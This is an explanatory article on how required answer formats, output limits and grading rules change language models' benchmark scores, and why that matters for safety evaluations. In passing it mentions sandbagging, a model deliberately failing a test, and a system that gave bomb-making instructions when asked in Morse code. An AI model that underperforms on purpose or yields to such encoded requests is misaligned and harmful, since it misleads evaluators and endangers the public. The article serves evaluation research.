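# How answer format affects what an AI model can do, and what this means for safety evaluations

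## What does a test of a model measure, and what is an answer style?

A language model is a program that continues text. Most claims about what such models can do rest on tests, each with a set of questions, a rule for how to answer, and a procedure for marking. The rule for answering can change the mark, because a model may solve a problem in ordinary prose but fail it when it must fill in a form.

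In an example from *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a model must work out Eliza's pay for a 45-hour week. She earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. Working in plain text, GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, calculated an overtime rate of $12 and added $60 in overtime to $400 in regular pay, correctly getting $460. It got the problem wrong when the researchers imposed a format restriction. The formats in their experiments were notations that programs use to exchange data, chiefly JSON, which puts information into labelled fields such as {"answer": 460}.

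GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that several newer ones lose little or nothing when they answer in JSON. Still, an examiner who saw only GPT-3.5-turbo's formatted answer would have wrongly concluded that it could not do overtime arithmetic.

### How a model comes to answer as it does

A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next token, given the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it: p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

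Each token a model writes depends only on the text before it, so an answer can benefit from reasoning written before it (a chain of thought) but not from an explanation written after it. Tam and colleagues encountered this problem with a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, joined together. When they switched on JSON mode, a setting that forces the output to be valid JSON, every GPT-3.5-turbo response put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model gave its answer before writing any reasoning.

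Settings that enforce a format usually restrict which tokens the model can choose. At each step, the software sets the probability of any token that would break the required grammar to zero and rescales the rest. This doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Asking for JSON in the instructions instead changes the text that the model continues. Researchers disagree about which of the two reduces accuracy more. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the request, while *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes it mainly to the enforcement.

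A model's preferences among formats come from training. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of web pages, books and code. The resulting model continues text well but has no settled way of answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) has it write its own answers and makes the highly scored ones more likely. These later stages produce an assistant with habits, such as using headings and bullet points, writing courteously, explaining readily and declining certain subjects. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes roughly the same division, in which raw text provides the basis for a model's abilities and examples of instructions with responses shape how the model uses those abilities when someone sets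 a task.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the division is an analytical convenience, but it helps explain results like Eliza's. If a model learned arithmetic from one kind of text and form-filling from another, the two skills may not work together. In *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) make a related suggestion. They hypothesize that models handle some formats better than others because they saw some more often in training. Consistent with this, a little fine-tuning on examples in many formats sharply narrowed the differences in their experiments.

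Fine-tuning doesn't have to change all of a model's parameters. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original parameter matrix W and learns a small correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. The model then computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Researchers can therefore give a model a new skill or manner for little money and compare the result with the original.

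### From answers to a score

A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a method for scoring the answers. The parts that matter most for answer style are the prompt, the output rule and the grader. The prompt contains the question and often includes instructions or worked examples. The output rule specifies the form of the answer, such as a single letter. The grader compares the model's answer with the correct one, and may be a person, a short program that searches for a pattern, or another language model.

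Li and colleagues write the score on a benchmark *b* as

s_b = M(D_b, π, δ, ρ, f_θ) + ε_b

where D_b is the set of items, π the way of prompting, δ the method of choosing tokens, ρ the rule for extracting and marking answers, and f_θ the model. M stands for the whole procedure that combines them, and ε_b for noise such as ambiguous questions. They do not mean it as a formula for estimating anything. Its use is as a reminder that the model is one argument among five, and that a change in any of the other four can move the score while the model stays exactly the same.

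Consistent practices for evaluating models are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In it, the US standards agency asks for comments on a draft guide by the end of March 2026.

### The range of answer styles

"Answer style" means everything about how a model answers, apart from the answer itself. Styles range, very roughly, from cosmetic differences to ones with important consequences.

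The most cosmetic part of an answer style is its typography, such as whether the final answer is in bold, in italics, in double brackets or has no markup. Do and colleagues tested seven such wrappings among their fifteen formats. A human reader would barely notice the difference, but a program that looks for the answer between two asterisks can't find it without them.

The choice between prose and a data format such as JSON or XML can change how much a model writes and in what order, as the letter puzzle showed. A JSON form with a field for reasoning is also very different from one with room only for a number, though both are called "JSON output".

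Answer styles also differ in whether the model chooses from listed options or comes up with the answer itself. On a multiple-choice item, it may give the letter B or write out the text of option B. An open item, which lists no options, is arguably a different task, because options give away information and allow guessing.

Tone is harder to classify. A confident reply commits to one answer, while a hedged reply may name two and advise consulting an expert. A grader that requires one answer will mark the hedged reply wrong, even if it lists the right answer first.

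On problems with several steps, whether the model writes out its reasoning matters more than any of these, because it needs somewhere to keep the intermediate results. Many recent models reason at length in a separate passage before the visible reply, so their final answer can be short even when their reasoning is long. An evaluator therefore has to know whether that separate reasoning was switched on.

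The broadest style is persona, the character a model speaks as. A prompt can set a persona for one conversation, and training can set it permanently. A persona comes with a tone, and usually a format and typical length. It may also come with a level of competence, so a model that plays a confused beginner might give a beginner's answers.

### Four reasons for a failed item

When a model scores zero on an item, it may lack the ability. It may have the ability but too little room to use it in the required format. It may have produced the right answer in a form the grader didn't recognize. Or it may be able to answer but not do so, because of habit, refusal or intent.

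An invented item shows how little we can learn from the score about which of these happened. The item asks how many millilitres of a 30% acid solution a technician must dilute with water to make 600 millilitres at 5%. The answer is 100, because the final mixture must contain 30 millilitres of acid (5% of 600), and 30 divided by 0.30 is 100. The output rule requires a JSON object with one field, "answer", and the grader gives a point if that field holds the number 100.

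| Reason for the failure | Output | Score | Same model, changed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the ability | {"answer": 180} | 0 | With space for working, it takes 30% of 600 and again gets 180 |
| Too little room | {"answer": 30} | 0 | With space for working, it finds the 30 ml of acid, then divides and gets 100 |
| Grader misses the answer | {"answer": "100 ml"} | 0 | A human marker accepts the answer |
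| Could answer but does not | {"answer": null} | 0 | It declined because of the word "acid"; asked about diluting syrup, it gets 100 |

Every row has the same score. A careful evaluator would read the outputs, but they offer only limited clues. A model that fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, could also write 180, and that answer alone would not distinguish it from a model that cannot do the sum. An evaluator can tell the cases apart with a second test that changes something, as the last column shows.

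Each of the middle two reasons has a clear real example. For lack of room, Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o 100 hard competition math problems. The model solved about 56% when it could reason in free text and 17% when it had to reply with a JSON object that held only the answer. Adding a reasoning field to the JSON raised the score to 59%. Fan reports no failures in extracting answers, so the grader probably didn't cause the drop, and the recovery to 59% almost rules out the JSON notation itself. A model can also run out of room by reaching a token limit. When Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a long and elaborate JSON form under a limit of 2,048 tokens, it hit the limit on 49 of 100 problems and got 45 of those wrong.

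Grader failures can be just as large. Tam and colleagues graded GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to a set of school mathematics problems in two ways. The model scored 43.7% when a program searched for the exact phrase "The final answer is" followed by a number, and 75.5% when a second language model read the answers and picked out the final result. Li and colleagues gave a model of their own further pretraining, and its score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost half to 25.14. The score understated the model's reasoning, because the model often gave the right answer and then kept writing. A training setting had stopped it from learning when to end a text. When they corrected that setting and kept the same training data, the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the extra training.

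Do and colleagues propose a way to correct scores for right answers given in the wrong format. Suppose 60 of 100 answers follow the required format and 45 of those are correct. The usual score is 45%. Their estimate divides this by the 60% that followed the format, which gives 75%. This assumes that the other 40 answers would be right as often, which may well be false, for instance if a model breaks the format mainly on hard questions. Reading a sample of the rejected answers is slower but safer.

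Real failures do not always fit one row of the table. Lee and colleagues found that gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 88.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems in free text and about 29.5% when software enforced an XML format. The XML had a field for reasoning, but the model made little use of it and put placeholders in the answer field, such as a remark about proceeding to solve the problem by algebra. Its predecessor scored 86.7% under the same conditions. Lee and colleagues suspect that training for structured output had concentrated on JSON and did not carry over to XML. That would make this a failure of habit, although from outside it looks very much like a lack of room to reason.

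### Capability, propensity and elicitation

These cases call for defining capability as what a model can do on a task under a specified way of asking and answering. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. By this definition, GPT-3.5-turbo was capable of solving Eliza's problem in free text and not under the format restriction, and the two statements do not conflict. The claim "the model can't do X" is therefore incomplete on its own. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, says that without a statement of how the testers drew out the performance, a claim about capability "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

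Some writers define the word more strictly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence (having an ability) from performance (displaying it successfully), and cites an account on which a system has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The working definition leaves this question open.

Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Tests can easily confuse the two. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticizes tests of propensity for this, because a model may seem disinclined to do something that is too hard for it. Scoring the model's refusal of the acid question as an inability is the reverse error, because the refusal reflects a propensity.

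Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a model can give, through better prompts, tools or further training. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that weak elicitation makes testers underestimate a model, and that overfitted elicitation can also distort the result. On fairness, it says that marking should be the same for every model but prompts and settings need not be, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. Evaluators may therefore have good reason to run the same benchmark differently, depending on whether they want to rank models or find out the most a model can do.

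Safety evaluators usually need the second kind of answer, because some decisions about releasing or restricting a model depend on the claim that it cannot do something dangerous, such as help with a weapon or break into a network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. In one of its examples, the form of the request mattered. A system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, and this was discovered only after its release.

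The stage at which developers try to elicit a capability also matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, quotes a policy under which the developer runs preliminary tests and, if these cannot rule out a hazardous capability, goes on to in-depth tests with fine-tuning, tools and prompts meant to overcome refusals. The reviewers object that the policy never shows that this effort matches what a determined attacker would do. The preliminary tests are also a weak point. As the policy is worded, a model that scores low on them because of their format never reaches the in-depth tests, where the developer would try another format.

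## How much accuracy does a required format such as JSON cost?

Tam and colleagues started this debate in 2024 by claiming that format restrictions weaken a model's reasoning, and that stricter ones generally weaken it more. They compared ordinary prose with three ways of getting a formatted answer. The loosest was to have the model answer in prose and then convert that answer into a data format (JSON, XML or YAML). A stricter method was to request the format from the start, and the strictest was to use JSON mode. On three reasoning tasks (school mathematics problems, the last-letters puzzle, and tracking objects through a series of swaps), accuracy mostly fell as the restrictions tightened.

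On classification tasks, by contrast, where the model picks from a fixed list, models often did as well in JSON mode as in prose, or better. JSON mode clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, choose among 49 possible diagnoses for a patient. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers reduces errors.

They also checked whether formatted answers scored lower only because the grading software couldn't read them. On the letter puzzle, Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, scored 38 points lower in JSON than in prose. Only 0.15% of its JSON replies were unreadable, so they can't explain the loss. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, unreadable answers probably explain much of the loss on the school mathematics problems. It scored 87% when the prompt asked for JSON without naming any fields, and 23% when the prompt named them. About 60% of its JSON replies on this task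 were unreadable, so if each of those scored zero, it could have scored at most about 40%.

### Objections to the first results

In November 2024, .txt, which sells software for producing structured output, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the prompts were not comparable. The prose prompt for the letter puzzle described exactly how to lay out the answer. The JSON-mode prompt told the model it must use "the tool", but named no tool, listed no fields and never mentioned JSON.

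Kurt's other main objection was to the grading. Tam and colleagues had used a second language model to pick out the final answers. Kurt took one set of Llama's recorded prose replies to the letter puzzle and graded them three ways. The score was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the second language model, and 61% with a few looser search patterns, so the choice of grader alone changed the score by up to 26 points.

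With better prompts, Kurt found that Llama 3 8B did slightly better with structured output on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. These leads are small. The four-point lead on the letter puzzle, for example, is six questions out of 150. On the letter puzzle and the school mathematics, Kurt's "unstructured" prompt also asked for JSON, and the only difference was that no software enforced it. Those two comparisons therefore measure the effect of enforcing the format but leave out any effect of asking for it.

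Castillo, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed this in December 2024 and rewrote the prompts so that the unstructured condition used plain text. Llama 3 8B still lost no notable accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did about equally well in plain text and JSON on the mathematics and the letter puzzle, but did worse in JSON on the shuffled objects. With no worked examples in the prompt, it got 95% right in plain text and between 80% and 90% with three ways of producing JSON. With three worked examples, it got 93% in plain text and only 63% to 70% in JSON. By the end of 2024, Tam and colleagues' general claim had therefore lost much of its support, but at least one large drop in accuracy remained under fairer prompts.

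### Ten models and four formats

Lee and colleagues ran a much larger test, published in April 2026. They define the cost of a format as

format tax = performance with free-form answers − performance with the required format

If a model gets 84% in free text and 77% in JSON, the tax is 7 percentage points. A negative tax means that the format raised accuracy.

They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and four available only as online services. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic-grid puzzles. They tested writing quality separately. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown (a simple markup for headings and bullet points) and LaTeX (a typesetting language for scientific documents). Each template was short, with one part for the reasoning and one for the answer, so the models always had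 space to write out their reasoning.

Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer even when the format was invalid. They first graded the mathematics problems with an answer-matching program, but found that it missed correct answers more often in formatted replies than in free text. When they used a language model as the judge instead, the average accuracy loss on these problems fell from 10.1 points to 6.6. About a third of the apparent loss had been a grading error, much as Kurt had warned.

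The table shows each model's remaining accuracy loss, averaged over the three reasoning tasks and four formats. "Requested" means the prompt asked for the format, and "enforced" means software also blocked any token that would break it.

| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | Tax when requested (points) | Tax when also enforced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-32b | 67.1 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| qwen3-8b | 62.5 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
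| olmo3.1-32b | 72.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| olmo3-7b | 67.7 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| smollm3-3b | 42.9 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| nemotron3-nano | 56.2 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| gpt-5-nano | 61.9 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 70.8 | −2.5 | 15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | −2.5 | −4.3 (JSON only) |

For the first six models, which are the open-weight ones, Lee and colleagues compared free-form and formatted answers question by question in 144 cells, one for each combination of model, reasoning task and format, with and without enforcement. Accuracy was significantly worse in 72 cells and significantly better in 4. At their threshold (p < 0.05), chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split between losses and gains, so it might explain the four gains but not the 72 losses.

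Losses were most common in mathematics (40 of 48 cells) and the logic puzzles (26 of 48). No format was consistently the worst. In a few cells, accuracy rose because the required format prevented a bad habit. In free text, for example, olmo3.1-32b guessed without reasoning on 16% of the logic puzzles, which was harder to do when it had a reasoning field to fill.

Writing quality also fell when Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX. Scores from a language-model judge dropped by 5 to 16 points. The scores hardly changed when the judge saw the same prose without the markup, so it wasn't simply reacting to the markup's appearance.

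Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-5.4-nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only asked for a format. The large figure for gpt-5.4-nano in the last column comes from enforcing formats other than JSON, including the XML collapse described earlier. Enforcing JSON did not lower its accuracy on average.

Lee and colleagues can't tell how these models became resistant, because the companies don't publish how they train them. Familiarity with formats is a plausible reason, and it fits the earlier fine-tuning result from Do and colleagues. Do and colleagues' methods, which included fine-tuning, cut the standard deviation of GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy across seven ways of marking the final answer from about 15 points to less than one. If ordinary training can do this, the accuracy loss isn't a fixed property of JSON. However, four closed models from three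 companies are too few to show that newer models in general avoid the loss. The open-weight models in Lee and colleagues' study, at 3 to 32 billion parameters, are also small by current standards.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Constrained decoding is the usual name for the blocking of tokens described earlier. It changes the probability of each next token to

p_c(x_t | x_<t) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) · 1[x_t is valid under G]

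Here x_t is the next token, x_<t is the text so far, and G is the grammar of the format. The last factor is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 otherwise, and ∝ stands for the rescaling.

Enforcing a format can distort a model's answer. Suppose a form allows only "yes" or "no", followed immediately by a closing bracket. Without enforcement, the model starts with "yes" 90% of the time, but then closes the bracket immediately only 10% of the time, because it usually adds a qualification. It starts with "no" 10% of the time, and then closes the bracket immediately 90% of the time. Valid "yes" and "no" answers are therefore equally common, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. With enforcement, the model still starts with "yes" 90% of the time, because both words are allowed as first tokens. The software then forces the closing bracket, so 90% of the answers are "yes".

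Other researchers have designed methods to correct this bias by using the probability of the whole answer, p(x) · 1[x is valid under G], instead of working one token at a time. These methods can restore lost accuracy only if the bias caused the loss.

Lee and colleagues gave the open-weight models the same prompt with and without software that enforced the format. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it, so the request accounts for more than two thirds of the loss. In a separate count, 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect already showed it under the request alone. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92% without raising accuracy, so invalid formatting had not made the answers wrong.

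Requiring a format changes how much a model writes. In about 71% of pairs, the formatted answer was shorter than the free-form one, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong least often when the two answers were about the same length, and more than 40% of the time when the format shortened or lengthened the answer most. Some correct answers would have become wrong without any format, because Lee and colleagues drew a single random answer to each question. But the link with length suggests that asking for JSON lowers accuracy partly by shortening the written reasoning.

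Whether requesting a format or enforcing it reduces accuracy more probably varies by model, which may be why researchers disagree about it. For instance, gpt-5.4-nano had trouble with XML only when software enforced the format. An evaluator who sees a low score with enforcement should at least run the same prompt without it.

### Longer forms

The forms in that study were short. In June 2026, Fan used a much more demanding one. For each mathematics problem, the model had to restate the question, classify its type and difficulty, list every known and unknown value, choose a strategy, name likely pitfalls, describe and check each step, suggest another method of checking, and then give the answer. The instructions for the JSON form were 1,774 characters long, compared with 82 for the ordinary prompt to think step by step.

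A model might do worse under such instructions because of the extra work rather than because of JSON. Fan therefore wrote a prose control that asked for the same information under plain headings, with no special syntax. The difference in accuracy between ordinary reasoning and detailed prose measures the effect of the extra work, and the difference between detailed prose and detailed JSON should measure the effect of the notation. The table gives average accuracy over three runs on 100 of the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics.

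| Model | Ordinary reasoning (%) | Detailed prose (%) | Detailed JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Fan concludes that how much accuracy a model loses to a required format depends on how much spare capacity it has. Keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks uses the same text-generation process as the mathematics, and a model near its limit can't manage both. On easy school mathematics, where all four main models scored at least 90% with ordinary reasoning, the JSON format changed accuracy by no more than four percentage points.

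GPT-4o-mini fits this account best. It never reached the output limit, and raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens only moved its score from 34% to 36%. Its score fell sharply as the form got longer. In a separate set of runs, it scored 59.0% with ordinary reasoning, 58.3% with a two-field JSON form, 47.1% with a form that listed its steps, and 36.3% with the full form. Very little of the loss can therefore come from JSON itself.

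It is less clear that the full form uses up "capacity", because GPT-4o-mini may simply have done less mathematics. It wrote only slightly more in the full form than in free text (852 tokens against 752), and some of that went into classifying the problem and naming pitfalls. The prose control weakens this explanation, because it required the same extras and lowered accuracy far less, but Fan does not report how much of each reply was mathematical working.

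The result for Sonnet 4.6 is less reliable than it looks in the table. When Fan later repeated the full-form condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the corresponding earlier run, while its scores in the other repeated conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the company was serving the model. That may be right, but the change would have had to affect the full form and not the shorter ones. Until someone else repeats the test, it is uncertain whether Sonnet can handle the full form without losing accuracy.

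### Why the two studies disagree about Haiku 4.5

In Lee and colleagues' tests, Haiku 4.5 did slightly better in JSON than in free text on competition mathematics, but in Fan's tests it scored 36 points lower in JSON. The studies differ in the length of the form, the output limit and the difficulty of the problems. Fan's other runs help separate the effects of these differences, although the two-field and school-mathematics runs appear to have used the 2,048-token limit, which is not confirmed.

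| Problems | JSON form | Output limit (tokens) | Free text (%) | JSON (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest competition level | Full | 2,048 | 88.7 | 52.5 | Fan |
| Hardest competition level | Full | 8,192 | 88.7 | 84.0 | Fan |
| Hardest competition level | Two fields | 2,048 | 86.0 | 90.3 | Fan |
| School mathematics | Full | 2,048 | 96.0 | 96.0 | Fan |
| Mixed competition levels | Two fields | 8,192 | 91.8 | 92.9 | Lee and colleagues |

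The large drop appears only when hard problems, a long form and a low token limit are combined. Raising the limit removes most of the loss, and using a shorter form or easier problems removes all of it. Haiku's answers are long even in free text. On problems that both it and Sonnet solved, its median answer took 665 tokens, compared with 94 for Sonnet. The full form added to that length, so Haiku often reached the 2,048-token limit.

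Difficulty alone explains little, because the two-field form did not lower Haiku's accuracy even on the hardest problems. The studies don't really contradict each other, because Lee and colleagues tested a short form with plenty of room, while Fan tested a long form with too little.

With a higher token limit, Haiku scored 84.0% on the full JSON form, above the 80.7% it got in detailed prose. The 28-point gap between detailed prose and detailed JSON therefore mainly reflects the JSON version running out of tokens. Even with the higher limit, JSON scored 4.7 points below ordinary reasoning. The margin of error on the JSON score alone is more than three points, so this difference could be a small real loss of accuracy or mostly noise.

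### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If a model loses accuracy because it has to reason and format its answer at the same time, separating the two should help. Lee and colleagues tested this by asking the open-weight models to answer in free text and then, in a second request, to put that answer into the required format. Compared with doing both at once, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and fell significantly in 2.

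On the science questions, several models scored higher after reformatting than in free text. Reformatting probably turned some vague or hard-to-read answers into a definite letter, since it shouldn't add any knowledge of physics or chemistry. If so, the free-form scores on that test were slightly too low, and the true loss of accuracy from the required format is a little larger there than the published figure.

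Switching on the models' separate reasoning before the reply had a similar effect. Requiring a format lowered the six open-weight models' scores on the mathematics problems by an average of 5 to 10 points when this reasoning was off, but all six came within 3 points of their free-form scores when it was on, even though the prompt still asked for the format. (A later section discusses why written reasoning adds ability.) This method was less reliable than reformatting. It made 11 of the 72 combinations significantly worse and didn't restore the quality of writing in LaTeX.

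Fan used a single prompt with two phases. The model first solved the problem in natural language and then wrote its solution as JSON. To measure the benefit, Fan calculated

recovery = (delayed − simultaneous) / (free text − simultaneous)

where each term is an accuracy. For GPT-4o-mini this is (56.7 − 37.4) / (59.6 − 37.4), or 87%. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, a recovery of about 80%. GPT-4o did better with delayed formatting than with ordinary reasoning, 58.3% against 53.0%, perhaps because a prompt with clear phases helped it to organize its work.

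These recovery figures probably overstate the benefit of delayed formatting, because the delayed prompt also used a much shorter form. Fan's runs with forms of different lengths give a rough estimate of the form's effect. Haiku scored 86.0% when it filled in a shorter form while reasoning, compared with 82.0% with delayed formatting, so the shorter form could account for its whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.1% with the shorter form and 56.7% with delayed formatting, so the delay itself may account for roughly half of its gain. Lee and colleagues' two-step test is better evidence for the effect of delay because it kept the form the same.

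### Forced function calls

Separating reasoning from formatting matters especially for models that act through software. To search the web or run a program, a model usually makes a function call, in which it names a function and fills in the arguments. A developer can force the model to call a function or let it decide whether to call one.

Fan had GPT-4o-mini submit its answers to the hard mathematics problems through such a call. When the call was forced, the model wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them, and scored 10%, against 60% in free text. Its median output fell from 752 tokens to 328. When the call was optional, the model used it on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. When Fan split the task into two rounds, so that the model could reason before submitting an answer, it scored 59%. The notation of the call therefore can't explain the 10% score, since the model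 could use the same notation after a round of reasoning.

GPT-4o was better at combining an explanation with a call. When calls were optional, it wrote both on 70 of the 100 problems and scored 57%, about the same as its 56% in free text. A safety evaluator who tests an agent with forced calls should therefore check whether the model has any place to reason before each call. Without one, a model that can solve more than half of the problems could score only 10%.

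### Stronger models and the null results

Fan argues that newer models may seem resistant to format effects only because their tests were too easy. The main evidence is from Claude Opus 4.7, a larger Anthropic model, on 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It got 96.2% with ordinary reasoning and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems.

On 10 problems Opus was right only in free text, and on 3 it was right only in JSON. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 9% of the time. A set of hard science questions showed a similar loss of 4 points, which could also be due to chance. Pooling the two sets gives a significant result (p = 0.024), but Fan decided to pool them after seeing the data. Adding a third set, which Opus mostly failed in either format, makes the result non-significant. These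 results are consistent with JSON slightly reducing accuracy on hard problems, but they don't establish that it does.

The wider pattern across models has better support. Fan tested four models on four hard benchmarks. For each benchmark, Fan measured a model's capacity by its free-text accuracy on the others. JSON reduced accuracy more in models with less capacity (p = 0.004). The loss was generally negligible where a model scored above 90% in free text and largest where it scored below 70%.

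GPT-4o-mini lost 24 points on tracking shuffled objects, a kind of task on which Castillo had also found that it did poorly in JSON. The effect also depends on the kind of problem. On a test of professional knowledge, the JSON form raised Haiku's score by 15 points in law, perhaps because it made the model examine each option, but lowered it by 13 points in physics, where problems need a chain of calculations.

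Fan cites a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues that used causal inference to separate the effect of format from other influences and found no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. According to Fan, this suggests that earlier studies may have confused the effect of format with the effects of other differences between prompts. Kurt's objections and the near absence of a penalty on easy mathematics also suggest this.

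But a count of null results doesn't measure the size of an effect. In Lee and colleagues' data, 41 of the 48 cells for the science questions also showed no significant effect, close to the 43 of 48 above. Yet asking for JSON lowered the six open-weight models' scores on those questions by an average of about 7 points. The test had only 198 questions, too few to reliably detect a loss of that size in a single model. Yuan and colleagues' result is a good reason to expect little or no effect in an ordinary case, but it is weak evidence against the large losses that Fan and Lee and colleagues found on hard problems with several steps when they compared the same questions in both formats.

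### When the format changes the answer but not the accuracy

These studies all measure whether an answer is right. A format can also change which answer a model gives when many would be equally good. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) tested 44 models on 31 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", and asked for the reply as a single word or in JSON.

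The models' answers were more alike in JSON. When Parikh asked them to pick any word, "serendipity" made up 41% of the plain answers and 64% of the JSON ones, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Parikh measured how unusual each answer was by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is roughly the share of the other models' answers that match it. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, which is equivalent to a typical p rising from about 29% to 33%. The overall effect is therefore modest, and only six of the 44 models changed significantly when analyzed individually.

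Some individual answers changed much more. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, never answered "cerulean" in 20 plain requests for a colour, but gave that answer every time in JSON. Enforcing the format had almost no effect beyond that of asking for it, as Lee and colleagues had found for accuracy. XML had about the same effect as JSON, while YAML had no significant effect across the full set of prompts. Parikh suspects that models pick up the habit when developers train them to use tools, because they learn to send answers to software in JSON and XML. In tests of propensity, which often have no wrong answer, a model's choices in JSON may therefore be a poor guide to its choices in conversation.

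## Do multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same test agree?

Many well-known tests list several options and ask the model to pick one. Marking is quick because each item has one correct letter. But evaluators can read a model's choice in several ways, which sometimes give different answers. A model may also recognize the right answer in a list but be unable to produce it without one, or answer well without a list but choose a tempting wrong option when given one.

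### How evaluators read a model's choice

A language model produces only token probabilities, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as its choice on a multiple-choice question. The evaluator can compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D immediately after the question, compare the probabilities of the full answer texts, or let the model write a reply and have a program extract a letter from it.

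Suppose an item asks for the main cause of ocean tides. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wind | 0.15 | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| B. The gravity of the Moon | 0.60 | 0.032 | 0.50 |
| C. Earthquakes | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| D. The heat of the Sun | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.34 |

The letter rule picks B, which is correct, but the text rule picks A because "Wind" is a single token with a probability of 0.040, while option B has five tokens whose probabilities multiply to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.032. The text rule tends to favour short answers, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. It also penalizes answers that people can phrase in many ways, since this model might give a high probability to a phrasing that isn't on the list, such as "the Moon's gravity".

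Some evaluators correct for length by taking the geometric average of each option's token probabilities, shown in the last column. B then scores highest again, but D also rises far above A, largely because "of the" is easy to predict.

In June 2023, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and ran a public leaderboard of them, looked into why Meta's LLaMA 65B model scored much lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face reported that the model scored about 64% with software that looked at the answer letter and about 49% with software that compared full answers. The prompts also differed slightly, but the model and the questions were the same.

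Companies that sell access to their models often don't reveal these probabilities, so many evaluators now extract a letter from the written reply. This can also introduce errors. If the model writes "The answer is B. Option A is tempting because wind makes waves", a program that takes the last option letter mentioned will record A.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe making this mistake while testing models they had trained to reason in Greek. Their program took the last option mentioned as the model's answer, which penalized models that went on to explain why the other options were wrong. On one test, this gave a trained model a false lead of 29.8 percentage points, which disappeared when the program read the requested answer line first.

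Taking the first letter isn't reliable either, because some models reason before they answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that Llama 4, a later Meta model, rose from 76.7% to 93.0% on one test when the program looked for the last properly marked answer instead of the first. Another of Gringras's programs accepted any standalone capital letter, so it counted the "I" in replies that began "I can determine that" as an answer. This produced a 48-point difference between two agent frameworks, which shrank to 15 points after Gringras read the raw replies and fixed the program.

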